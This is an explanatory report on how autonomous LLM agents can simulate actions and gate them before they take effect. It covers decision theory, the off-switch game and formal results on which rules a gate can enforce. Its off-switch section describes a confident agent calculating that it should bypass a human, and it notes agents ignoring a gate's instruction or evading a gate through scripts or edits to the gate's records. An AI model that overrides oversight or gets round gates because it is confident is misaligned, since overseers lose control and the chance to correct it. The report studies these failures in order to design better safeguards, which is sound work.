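# Simulating and gating actions before they take effect: how autonomous agents can handle uncertainty

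## What it means to commit, to simulate first and to gate an action

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. Many current agents use a large language model (LLM) to read a task in ordinary language and then act through software tools that run commands, edit files, send messages or move money. Such an agent often cannot fully predict what an action will do. Its designers can address that uncertainty before the action takes effect in two ways. Pre-commitment simulation means working out an action's likely consequences in a model or copy of the world. A commitment gate holds a proposed action back from execution until stated checks pass. A simulation can be one of those checks, but engineers also use each method without the other. Both methods rely on assumptions about the current state of the world and how it works,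 which may be wrong.

### The commit

To commit an action is to let it take effect outside the agent. The term comes from databases. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced the idea to contract law, where parties negotiate until a signature or handshake makes the deal binding. A database transaction likewise either commits, and all its changes last, or aborts, and none do. After the commit, only a later "compensating" transaction can alter the effects, as when an employer who has underpaid someone pays the difference. Gray also distinguished "real" actions that nobody can undo, such as operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

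An agent's tools allow both reversible and irreversible actions. A programmer can restore the earlier version of an edited file, but can't make someone forget an email they have read. An action is irreversible when nobody can undo its effects with an acceptable amount of time, effort or money, even if undoing them is physically possible. Restoring a deleted directory may take an hour's work with a fresh backup and months without one.

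Designers differ on which actions count as committing. JevAct, the checking system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), covers every "write call", meaning a tool call that changes the environment, such as a booking or a cancellation. *MemTX* (2026), which concerns agents' stored memory, sorts tools into reversible and irreversible and gates only the irreversible ones. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts source-code edits and the final submission of a patch as commitment actions, and lets file reads, searches and diagnostic commands run freely. Most such edits are easy to reverse, but Xu and colleagues are worried about premature commitment, in which the agent acts before it has established the conditions that would justify the action, even though the action can still turn out well by luck.

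### A directory that may be in use

Suppose a cleanup agent manages disk space on a company's shared server, and an operator asks it to delete a directory that the server's inventory lists as disposable. Someone wrote that entry when the directory held leftovers from a finished project. Another team may have since started keeping live data there, and nothing required that team to update the inventory. The directory has no backup, so deletion is irreversible. Leaving it in place uses some disk space and delays the cleanup.

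The simplest agent runs the delete command as soon as its policy, the procedure it uses to choose its next action, produces the command. A more careful agent first proposes the deletion, then simulates it to find out which files would disappear and which programs would fail without them. A gate then checks the proposal against conditions, for instance that no program has written to the directory recently and that the operator has authority over the contents. If the checks pass, the agent commits the deletion.

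If they fail, the agent can revise the proposal to delete only the files that belong to the old project. It can also probe, which means taking a quick action with few side effects to learn whether the riskier one is safe. Reading the files' modification times is a probe. Renaming the directory for a day to see whether anyone complains is also a probe, but it could do more harm, because any job writing to the directory at the time would fail. After a revision or a probe, the loop starts again. When no action passes, the agent uses a fallback, such as waiting, asking a person or stopping.

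The fallback deserves as much thought as the checks. JevAct's loop runs propose, trigger, check, and commit or revise, where the trigger picks out the proposals that need checking. The agent gets two revisions of a write call, and the next proposal then commits without another check. This rule keeps the gate from blocking the agent forever. The second flag comes with an instruction to answer the user instead of calling the tool again, but an agent that ignored the instruction would delete the directory on its third attempt.

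A gate can make two kinds of error. In a false block, it refuses an acceptable action, such as deleting a directory that really is abandoned. In a miss, it allows an action it should have held, such as a deletion that destroys the other team's data.

### Four kinds of doubt

In its presentation of a textbook on decision algorithms, Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, lists uncertainty about the effects of one's own actions, the state of the environment, how others might respond, and one's model of how the world works. In the cleanup case, others' actions matter mainly for how they have changed the directory, so uncertainty about them counts as uncertainty about the state of the environment. An agent that works on someone's behalf also faces uncertainty about what it is authorized to do, which the list leaves out.

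The first question is whether anyone is using the directory now, and simulation cannot answer it. A simulator needs a starting state, and if the agent supplies the old inventory entry, the simulator may get every later step right and still wrongly predict that the deletion is harmless. Only a fresh observation helps, and even that can go out of date, because the other team could start writing a second after the cleanup agent looked. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes how the state an agent saw while planning can differ from the state when its action takes effect: copies of a database lag behind the original, a request can appear to fail after it has succeeded, and other actors change the same resource. The last check therefore belongs as close to the deletion as possible, ideally inside the same indivisible operation. The agent should not treat every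 change as a danger, however, because the paper points out that an audit note and a failed validation both alter a record, but only the failed validation makes the pending action unsafe.

Uncertainty can also come from chance in the outcome. Suppose a storage system is known to stop a certain share of long deletions halfway. The agent cannot tell by inspecting the system beforehand whether this deletion will be one of them. Simulation is well suited to this kind of uncertainty because many runs show how often each outcome occurs. The agent can then weigh the outcomes accordingly, although the real deletion may still stop halfway.

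Doubt about how the world works, or model uncertainty, would remain even if the agent could see every file. Does the delete command follow links into other directories? Does some program depend on the mere existence of this one? Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, keep this doubt apart from chance in their mathematics. Their agent is in one of *K* possible environments and does not know which. Each environment is a Markov decision process, a model that gives a probability for every next state once the present state and the action are fixed:

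*P*ₖ(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), for *k* = 1, …, *K*.

The probabilities inside environment *k* express chance. Not knowing which *k* is the true one is model uncertainty, and Zhang and colleagues attach no probabilities to it. As the agent observes transitions and rewards, it can rule out some values of *k*, but experience won't help it predict a fair coin toss. If the agent simulates in the wrong environment, more runs make its estimate more precise without correcting the error. It is better to simulate the same action in several candidate models, because differing results show that model uncertainty matters for this decision. Matching results are weaker evidence than they seem, since all the candidates may share one mistake. To reduce model uncertainty, the agent needs evidence from outside its models, which it can get from a test on the real software, a probe, or a person who knows the system.

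Even a perfect forecast would not resolve the doubt about authorization. The operator may have no authority over the other team's files, or may have meant only the old project's leftovers. A permission record, a written rule or a person's reply can settle this. Simulation can help that person by producing the list of files, which they should see before saying yes. Permission may also no longer hold by the time the agent acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) treats any authorization check made before the action as provisional, because the state may change in the meantime and a reservation may expire or be used up. If an agent combines all four doubts into a single confidence figure, people cannot tell from it which remedy to try.

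### Simulation, from Craik to language models

The psychologist Kenneth Craik described the idea of simulating first in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), where he proposed that thought works by modeling. A person translates outside events into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a prediction. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head can, he argued, try out alternatives and choose the best before the situation arises. People can design a bridge this way without building each candidate and sending a train over it. Shipbuilders did the same with a physical model when they tested the design of the *Queen Mary* in a tank. For Craik, a model must share the "relation-structure" of the process it models in the respects under consideration, but it need not look like that process. Lord Kelvin's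 tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys and levers, looked nothing like a tide but combined oscillations as the sea does. Craik added that any such model must break down somewhere because it differs from its object.

Craik's small-scale model is what agent researchers now call a world model, meaning anything that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A rollout is a chain of these predictions, each starting from the state predicted by the one before. The predictions can come from sources that fail in quite different ways.

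One source is a learned model. For agents that work through text, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, write the prediction as

*ŝ*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *s*ₜ is the state that the agent can see, *a*ₜ the candidate action and *ŝ*ₜ₊₁ a textual description of what would follow. The cleanup agent would supply the directory listing and the delete command, and get back an account of the server afterward. In *SimuRA* (2025), a policy module proposes a few actions, a world model predicts the outcome of each, and a critic module compares the outcomes with the goal and selects an action. A learned model can cover situations for which nobody has written a simulator. Its answers can also be fluent and false; Li and colleagues note that free-form text does little to enforce consistency or completeness.

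An agent can also predict an action's effects by running it in a copy or sandbox, where the action executes but its effects stay contained. On a duplicate of the server, the delete command treats links exactly as it would on the original, so the agent doesn't have to guess. Errors come from differences between the copy and the original. For example, a copy made last night lacks this morning's data, and the other team's jobs may not run there. Some parts of the world can't be copied, such as the people who would receive an email.

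The third possibility is to calculate the outcome in a formal model. Someone writes down the states, the actions and the rules that connect them, and an algorithm computes the probability of a bad outcome or proves that none can occur. For the cleanup agent, the model might be a graph of which programs read which directories. The conclusion is mathematically certain only about the graph, so if the graph omits a program, a valid calculation can conclude that a directory is unused when that program still reads it.

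Li and colleagues describe hybrid systems in which an LLM writes executable code that serves as the world model. Running the code is exact and repeatable, but its rules began as the LLM's guess.

### Gates and their names

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the gate a formal definition. It is a function *g* that takes the history *h* of effects committed so far, the proposed action *a* and a list of scores *q* from whatever judges the action:

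*g*(*h*, *a*, *q*) ∈ {allow, block, substitute *a*′}.

The function must return its answer before the action commits. A block counts as an action with no external effect. This is reasonable for the cleanup agent as long as the disk is not about to fill up, but when waiting does harm, the convention leaves that harm out.

Gates differ from other safeguards in when they act. *Cordon* (2026) classifies controls on an agent's effects by when they operate: before planning, when the agent calls a tool, during execution, before results are released, and after the effect. Early controls can prevent damage. Later ones can inspect more of the agent's actual behavior, but may come too late to stop an irreversible action.

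Neither "pre-commitment simulation" nor "commitment gate" is a standard term, so anyone searching the literature will need other terms. Planning researchers call simulation before acting "lookahead". *Dyna-Mind*, a framework for training agents, calls it "vicarious trial and error", referring to work on human cognition. Programmers call it a "dry run", which the tutorial *Dry-Run* connects with options in tools such as rsync and terraform that show what a command would change without changing it.

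The most common word for a gate is "guardrail". Ray uses it for monitors that block, rewrite or escalate a proposed action, and other writers also use it for filters on a chatbot's text. A "shield" is a gate placed over a learned policy. Ray points out that work on shields usually assumes a formal model of the environment and a safety condition that a program can check without error. In control engineering, a "safety filter" replaces a controller's command with a safe one if the command would lead into danger, and otherwise lets it through. JevAct uses "write gate" for its check on write calls, and Zheng and colleagues use "commit guard" for a check at the point where a change takes effect.

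The word "commitment" has other uses that could cause confusion. In game theory, pre-commitment means deliberately binding oneself in advance, for example by handing over a deposit. *Pre-Commitment*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, explains that an agent that has credibly bound itself can make others act differently, and that a penalty larger than any gain from backing out is enough to bind it. Pre-commitment simulation has nearly the opposite aim, since it takes place while every option is still open.

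Researchers on cooperating agents use "commitment" to mean a promise. In the paper by Zhang and colleagues, for example, one agent may promise another to free up a tool by a certain time. Formally, the agent promises to be in one of an agreed set of states at time *T* with probability at least *p*, whichever of *K* possible environments it turns out to be in. A cleanup agent that promised to free disk space by midnight would have made such a commitment before touching any files.

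*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses "action commitment" to mean the earliest point in an LLM's reasoning after which its preferred action no longer changes. In the decisions studied, the median position of that point was about halfway through the reasoning. A cleanup agent could therefore settle on deletion long before it finished reasoning, while the directory was still intact and a gate could still hold the command.

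## The decision theory of checking before acting

### The threshold rule

A commitment gate needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable, and the simplest one compares expected values. Suppose an action gains *G* if it turns out to be safe and loses *L* if it turns out to be harmful, and let *p* be the probability of harm. If doing nothing is worth zero, acting is worth on average

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

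This is above zero only when

*p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

When the gain and the loss are equal, the agent may act at any risk below 50%. When the loss is much larger than the gain, doubling the loss roughly halves the acceptable risk.

For the cleanup agent, suppose deleting an unused directory is worth 1, destroying another team's live data is worth −100, and 3% of the directories that the inventory lists as disposable are still in use. Deleting one without checking has an expected value of 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 100 = −2.03. Deletion is worthwhile only if the probability that the directory is in use is below 1/101, or about 0.99%. The agent should leave the directory alone, although 97% of such deletions would go well. If it deleted such directories anyway, a company that judged it by its success rate would rate it highly even though it did more harm than good.

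Like Ray's definition of a gate, the rule assumes that doing nothing causes no loss. If leaving the directory in place causes a loss of *D*, the threshold rises to (*G* + *D*)/(*G* + *L*). On a disk that is about to fill up, *D* might be 3. The threshold would then be about 4%, so deleting at a 3% risk would be better than doing nothing.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the agent can first run a check, such as a test for recent writes to the directory. The check costs 0.1 to run, flags 90% of the directories that are in use, and wrongly flags 5% of those that are not. The agent deletes only the directories that pass. Out of 10,000 listed directories, 300 are in use and 9,700 are not. Of these, 30 that are in use and 9,215 that are not pass the check, so a directory that passes has a 0.32% chance of being in use, well under the threshold. The company gains 9,215 from the good deletions,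 loses 3,000 from the bad ones and pays 1,000 for the checks, for a net gain of 0.52 per listed directory.

If the check detects only half of the directories in use, it passes the other 150, and the risk after a pass is 1.6%. The check cuts the risk nearly in half, but the gate should still block the action.

| What the agent does | Average value per directory | Risk when it deletes |
|---|---|---|
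| Deletes at once | −2.03 | 3% |
| Leaves the directory | 0 | none |
| Deletes after a pass from the 90% check | 0.52 | 0.32% |
| Deletes after a pass from the 50% check | −0.68 | 1.6% |

The weaker check is a waste of 0.1, because the agent should leave the directory whatever the result. Information has value in a decision only if some result would change what the decision-maker does. Ronald Howard built his information value theory of 1966 around the economic advantage of reducing one's uncertainty, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) draws heavily on it. The value of a check with result *r* is

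E*ᵣ*[maxₐ E(*U* | *a*, *r*)] − maxₐ E(*U* | *a*),

where *U* is the value of the outcome and *a* ranges over the available actions. The first term is what the agent can expect if it chooses after seeing the result, and the second is what it can expect if it chooses now. For the 90% check the difference is 0.62, from which the agent still has to subtract the cost of 0.1. A perfect check would let it delete every unused directory and no others, which is worth 0.97. No check of any kind is worth more than that here.

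These results depend on the estimate that 3% of the listed directories are in use, which may be wrong. If the true figure is 10%, a directory that passes the 90% check has a 1.2% chance of being in use, which is too high to justify deleting it. An agent that still believed the 3% figure would delete after every pass and lose about 0.25 per directory on average. The check's error rates are also estimates, and they may be hard to measure when the check is an automated judge such as an LLM.

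Sometimes the agent has no single probability to use. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, distinguish decisions under risk, where the probabilities are available, from decisions under uncertainty, where only the possible outcomes are known. An agent that can only narrow the share of directories in use to between 1% and 10% could calculate with 10%, the worse figure, and keep the gate shut. It would avoid the losses just described but produce many false blocks if the true figure is low.

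### When to stop thinking

A simulation differs from a test for recent writes in that it brings no new observation. The agent works out consequences of what it already believes. That can still improve a decision, and it still costs time and money, so the same comparison of benefit and cost applies. Russell and Wefald developed this idea in 1991 under the name rational metareasoning, where metareasoning means reasoning about one's own reasoning. They defined the value of a computation *c* for an agent with beliefs *b*, as *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates it, along these lines:

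VOC(*c*, *b*) = expected improvement in the decision from doing *c* and then continuing optimally − cost of the computations.

The agent performs the computation with the highest value. When no computation has positive value, it stops computing and takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. For the cleanup agent, running the deletion in a sandbox again is worthwhile only if the run could plausibly change the decision and the improvement would outweigh the resources the run would use.

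The formal version treats thinking as a separate decision problem, a Markov decision process in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations. A computation in this model has no external effects, so its only direct consequence is its cost. Agents that use software tools do not fit the model neatly. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, applies the benefit-cost view to reasoning, gathering evidence and verifying outcomes, and notes that these are not all internal computations. An agent may have to interact with the environment to get an observation, and the same tool may both return information and carry out actions. Probes can also change the environment, so their cost has to include any side effects.

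Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. To know what a simulation is worth, the agent has to consider the results it might get, the action it would choose after each, and the further simulations that each result would make worthwhile. That can be harder than the original problem. The agent could first work out whether the estimate is worth making, but that raises the same problem again. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* calls the optimal solution intractable, but adds that doing some metareasoning can be better than doing none or attempting the full calculation.

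The usual shortcut is to value each computation myopically, as if the agent had to act right after it. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) makes this assumption, so its agent only has to predict how much one step of thinking would improve its plan.

A myopic agent can stop checking too early but not too late. *Selecting Computations* (Hay et al., 2012) proves that wherever the myopic policy performs a computation, the optimal policy does too. For example, suppose the cleanup agent has two different checks, each of which detects half of the directories in use, wrongly flags 5% of the rest and costs 0.05. Neither is worth running alone, since a single pass leaves the risk at 1.6%. But if their errors are independent, passing both brings the risk down to 0.85%, and running one check, then the other if the first passes, has a net value of about 0.03. A myopic agent would run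 neither, because it evaluates each check on its own.

*Selecting Computations* also shows that the expected number of computations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. With the cleanup figures, that limit is 0.97/0.1, or fewer than ten checks on average.

An agent calculates the value of further thinking from its own beliefs, so the calculation doesn't protect it when those beliefs are wrong. If all its models share a mistake, its simulations agree, and it stops because it concludes that another run could not change its decision. A check from outside the models, such as a log of past reads, could be worth far more than the agent calculates.

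### Why waiting can beat acting

The threshold rule compares acting now with never acting. Often the agent can also wait, and if it will know more later, waiting may be better even when the risk is below the threshold. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied environmental decisions such as whether to develop a wild valley. They showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits the value of waiting when a decision is irreversible and the decision-maker expects to learn more.

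*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives an example with two periods. An irreversible project costs 1 and pays back either 2 or nothing, with equal probability, and the payoff becomes known before the second period. Starting now has an expected net value of zero, so by that measure it is no better or worse than not starting at all. Someone who waits can start the project if it will pay 2 and avoid it if it will pay nothing, which gives an expected net gain of ½ in the second period. If a benefit in the second period is worth β times the same benefit now, waiting is worth ½β.

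This ½β is the quasi-option value, the extra value of postponing that comes from expecting to learn. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the general case as

E[max{*B*(0, θ), *B*(1, θ)}] − max{E[*B*(0, θ)], E[*B*(1, θ)]},

where *B*(0, θ) and *B*(1, θ) are the second-period benefits without and with the project, and θ is the unknown fact. In the first term the decision-maker learns θ and then chooses. In the second term they choose on the averages. The difference can never be negative, because someone who knows the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them. Fisher describes it as a value of information that is conditional on not having gone ahead in the first period. Once the valley is under concrete, the same facts are of no use for this decision. If it were possible to undo the project and recover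 the cost, there would be no such reason to wait.

Waiting is not always better. Traeger raises the payoff in the good case from 2 to 4, which makes starting now worth 1. Postponing without learning is worth β, since the same project comes one period later, and learning adds ½β. Postponing is therefore better only if 1½β is more than 1, that is, if β is above 2/3. If delay removes more than a third of the value, the decision-maker should start now and accept the risk.

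The same reasoning changes the answer for the cleanup agent. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the directory is in use, which is below the 0.99% threshold. Deleting now is worth 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495. If the agent has written to the other team and can count on a correct reply tomorrow, waiting is worth 0.995β, which is better unless one day's delay destroys about half of the benefit. A gate that applied only the threshold rule would allow a deletion that the agent should have postponed.

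This argument for waiting holds only if the agent has a real prospect of learning something. The OECD lists the opportunity to gather new information as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If the other team has disbanded and nobody will reply, waiting only delays the work. The choice also may not be all or nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) finds that some of its conclusions about this option value need modification when the developer can choose any level of development. A cleanup agent often has a similar choice, since it can delete the files that clearly belong to the old project and leave the rest until it knows more.

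Delay can also do harm. Schut and Wooldridge describe MYCIN, an early expert system for infectious diseases, which could not reach a decision until a test was complete, even if positively identifying an infection took 48 hours. A physician often has to decide earlier, from the first signs of bacterial growth. Waiting may even cause irreversible harm, for example if a disk fills up and a database stops recording orders that nobody can reconstruct.

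### Asking a person

Asking a person a question is also a check, and it takes their time and attention. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out when software should ask. His example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

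Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the system does and what the user wants. The expected value of each option is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service. Acting is best when that probability is high, doing nothing is best when it is low, and asking is typically best in between. Asking interrupts the user, so it is worse than acting if the user wants the service, but it is better than acting if the user does not. The points where the lines cross give two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. The thresholds depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted action is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer before it acts. Users could also set the thresholds themselves.

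For the cleanup agent, suppose that interrupting a person reduces the payoff by 0.2 and that the person always knows whether the directory is in use. Asking then has an expected value of (1 − *p*) − 0.2. The agent should delete without asking only if the risk is below 0.2%, ask if it is between 0.2% and 80%, and leave the directory alone above that. At the original risk of 3%, asking has an expected value of 0.77, compared with 0.52 for the automatic check. If the 90% check passes, the remaining risk of 0.32% is low enough to make deleting better than doing nothing, but asking is better still when this person is available.

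The value of asking depends as much on how reliably people answer approval prompts as on the agent's own estimate of the risk. If the person approves every harmless deletion but also half of the harmful ones, asking at a 3% risk has an expected value of −0.73, and the agent should leave the directory alone.

So far the agent has asked because its designer made it weigh the options this way. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) whether an agent would have its own reason to accept human control. A robot wants to maximize the human's utility but is unsure what the human wants. It can act directly and bypass oversight, switch itself off, or let the human decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets out the payoffs: the action yields a utility *U* that the human knows and the robot does not, and switching off yields zero. A rational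 human lets the action go ahead only if *U* is positive. The robot's advantage from deferring is therefore

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

This value has the same form as the quasi-option value, except that the information comes from the human instead of from next period's news. It is never negative, so a robot uncertain about *U* has a reason not to disable its off switch.

The main objection is that this reason disappears as the robot becomes certain. With the cleanup figures and a perfectly informed person whose time is free, deferring gains 0.97 at a 3% risk, 0.1 at a 0.1% risk, and nothing at zero risk. If the person makes mistakes, deferring can be worse than acting alone. Suppose they refuse one harmless deletion in 20 but stop every harmful one. An agent that puts the risk at 0.01% expects 0.99 from acting alone and only 0.95 from deferring, so it would bypass them.

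*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who communicates a preference to a robot, which uses it to estimate the human's utilities with a machine-learning model. The paper proves that if the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human's rationality is bounded, the robot keeps the switch only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty does not guarantee that it will. The paper concludes that designers should not build AI systems on models that fail to account for uncertainty. It leaves open whether they could choose starting beliefs for the robot that favor deferring.

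This happens even when the robot's certainty is unjustified. An agent that is very confident in a wrong model calculates that asking is pointless exactly when a person could have corrected it. This is a strong argument for a gate that the agent cannot bypass, whatever its estimate of the risk.

### Persisting with a plan

An agent that checks its options at every step may never finish anything. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) noted that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. They concluded that a limited agent should commit to plans, meaning persist with them (elsewhere in this report, committing means letting an action take effect). Under a strategy they called filtering, the agent sets aside new options that conflict with its current plan, unless an option looks important enough to trigger an override.

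In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested how committed an agent should be to its plan. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent brings tiles to holes and avoids obstacles while objects appear and disappear. They compared bold agents, which finish their whole plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. The experiments showed that sticking to a plan can improve an agent's performance. Performance depended on how often the agent reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much the agent knew and how reliably its actions worked.

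In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated and extended the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and earned more for tiles that matched the shape of a hole. She ran 51 trials for each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change. The more committed agents tended to score higher. The difference between the most and least committed agents was modest, and it was statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and fastest.

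As the world sped up, the advantage of commitment grew, peaked, and then shrank. Pollack explains this by two losses that both increase with the rate of change. In a slow world, an agent has time to think about everything, so it gains little by thinking less. In a faster world, an agent loses more with each minute of deliberation, which favors the committed agent, but the committed agent also misses more good opportunities. In the fastest world, both kinds of agent failed at most of their tasks.

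These results apply only partly to the cleanup agent. A Tileworld agent that misses a change loses some points, and another hole soon appears. In the threshold rule, *L* is then about as small as *G*, so a bold agent risks little. Most of the cleanup agent's work is similar. It can list files, sort them and draft its deletions without stopping to reconsider, since a mistake means only a little repeated work. For the deletion itself, however, *L* is a hundred times *G*, and the observations behind the plan may be hours old by then. The agent can therefore work boldly through the reversible steps, then check again just before it deletes anything.

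## What a gate can enforce when its checks are reliable

Even if every check a gate runs is correct, the gate has to decide before the action commits, so it can use what has happened so far but not what the agent will do later. It can stop only the actions that pass through it. Refusing an action may also fail to prevent harm. For example, a car that gets no new command keeps moving.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

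In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. These monitors have a record of the steps so far, but no information about future steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that they can enforce only safety properties.

A safety property is a rule whose every violation is visible in some finite history. If *P* is the set of runs that the rule allows and σ is a run, then

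σ ∉ *P* implies that, for some *i*, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P* for every τ,

where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of σ and τ is any continuation. Those first *i* steps are a bad prefix, a history that nothing the agent does later can repair. "Never delete a directory that a program has open" is a safety property, because a history that includes such a deletion stays bad whatever follows. "Every team eventually gets an answer" is not, because however long a team has waited, the answer could still come.

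A monitor can enforce a safety property by running a small state machine alongside the program. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. The machine has two states. It starts in the first, and a file read moves it to the second, which has no transition for sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops the program.

People who write such a rule usually want to keep the file's contents from leaking. But a message reveals nothing about the file if the program would have sent the same message whatever the file contained. To check this, the monitor would have to compare this run with others that did not happen. It can therefore enforce only the cruder rule, which also blocks harmless messages.

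There are also safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. One example is the rule that nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a resource. The monitor can detect a violation after 60 seconds, but it cannot stop time from passing. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can halt the program before it exceeds the limit. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes later work that separates actions a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe, and *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) applies the distinction to safeguards on AI systems. For the cleanup agent, a gate controls the deletions but not the other team's jobs. If the rule were that no job may ever try to write to a deleted directory, a job could break it a week after the deletion, so the gate could guarantee compliance only by refusing every deletion.

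The gate also has to cover every route to the forbidden effect. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and that the rule's definition of "send" must include them all. A gate on the delete command won't protect files if the cleanup agent can run a script that deletes them or can edit the gate's own records.

### Ray's theorem

A gate that refuses everything never lets a violation through, so a useful theory also has to limit false blocks. Ray therefore requires the gate to be both sound and transparent. Soundness means that no bad prefix ever commits, whatever the agent proposes. Transparency means that the gate changes nothing if everything the agent proposes complies with the rule.

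Ray's Theorem 1 applies when the gate is deterministic, its checks are truthful, and at least one run satisfies the rule. Ray proves that such a gate can be both sound and transparent if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can compute whether any given finite history has a bad prefix. In the main version of the theorem, the gate's memory consists of a fixed number of registers plus counters, such as one for each recipient of money. If the gate can run any program, the second condition requires only that some program can determine, for every finite history, whether it has a bad prefix.

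One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the recognizer on the committed history followed by each proposed action, and refuses the action if the result would be a bad prefix. The gate is sound because it never lets a bad prefix commit. It also never interferes with a compliant run, since such a run contains no bad prefix.

For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some endless run *x* breaks the rule, although at every point the agent could still have continued in a way that complied. Suppose the agent proposes the steps of *x* one by one. At each step, the gate has the same history as it would in a run that complies, where transparency requires it to allow the step, so it must allow the step here too. The gate therefore allows all of *x* and is not sound.

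A sound and transparent gate must also be able to recognize acceptable histories, because it can be used to test any finite history. A tester feeds the history to the gate one step at a time and rejects it if the gate refuses or changes any step. Transparency guarantees that every acceptable history passes, and soundness guarantees that every bad one fails.

A gate can enforce only safety properties, even if it decides partly at random or replaces forbidden actions with permitted ones. A good replacement may still leave the user better off than a refusal. When the checks can be wrong, the limits become statistical, and Ray treats them separately.

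### A cap on transfers and a promise to confirm

Ray's running example is an assistant that can send email and move money. One of its rules caps the total it may transfer to any one recipient in a day. Suppose the cap is $1,000 and the assistant proposes transfers of $600, $300 and $200 to the same recipient. Each is below the cap, so a gate that checked them separately would allow all three, for a total of $1,100. A gate that keeps a running total allows the first two, refuses the third, and would still allow a transfer of $100. It needs a counter for each recipient and day, and a clock that the assistant cannot set. With these, the gate meets both of Ray's conditions, and the assistant cannot get around the cap by splitting a large payment into small ones.

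A rule might require that every payment eventually be followed by a confirmation. Refusing a payment may block an agent that was about to confirm, but if the gate allows it, the agent may never confirm, and by then the money is gone. A better memory would not help the gate, because compliance depends on what the agent does next. A forecast of the agent's behavior would not count as a truthful check, since the checks in the theorem concern only the history and the proposed action.

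Often the best solution is to change the rule. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by keeping one record per payment. A deadline such as "confirm within an hour" is less helpful. The gate can detect a missed deadline but can't prevent it, because it can't stop the hour from passing or make the agent confirm. Schneider gives a similar example, in which a seller who has received a payment may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can enforce that rule, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

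### Staging and undo

A gate cannot enforce the confirmation rule because a payment is final as soon as it commits. Ray contrasts the gate with an edit automaton, a monitor that can hold an action back and release it later. The automaton keeps the payment in a buffer and sends it only when the agent issues the confirmation. Engineers call this staging. An email draft works this way, as does a "send" button that waits 30 seconds. Staging can enforce the rule only if the confirmation can come before the payment. If the recipient confirms only after receiving the money, the payment stays in the buffer forever.

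Staging also lets a gate examine several actions together. *Cordon* records an agent's local changes in recoverable form and holds its external effects until the task is complete. It then checks the whole set, including who authorized the effects and which data they came from, and either releases the approved effects or aborts. Under a similar definition in *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a task commits only if it meets its conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for the intermediate effects.

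An agent cannot stage everything, because later steps may need a real answer from an earlier one. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles each tool according to how reversible its effects are. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. The reservations go through at once, because they are refundable or the agent can cancel them for a fee, and the agent gets the providers' real replies. Atomix holds the email in a queue and tells the agent only that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order of dependency and discards the email.

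In a test with 500 invalid and 500 valid emails, Atomix sent none of the invalid ones and all of the valid ones. This result depends on developers labeling tools correctly. If a developer has marked the email tool as reversible, the message goes out immediately.

When a task has several irreversible effects, even a correct label may not be enough. For example, an agent may have to release a payment and a contract together or not at all. Databases solve this problem with two-phase commit. A coordinator first sends every participant a request to prepare, and each one that accepts guarantees that it can finish. The coordinator sends the instruction to commit only if all of them accept. Every service must offer that guarantee for the method to work, and ordinary email and payment services generally don't. Without it, the agent may release the payment and then be unable to release the contract.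 Mohammadi and colleagues call this a partial commit and say that software above the level of the tools cannot rule it out.

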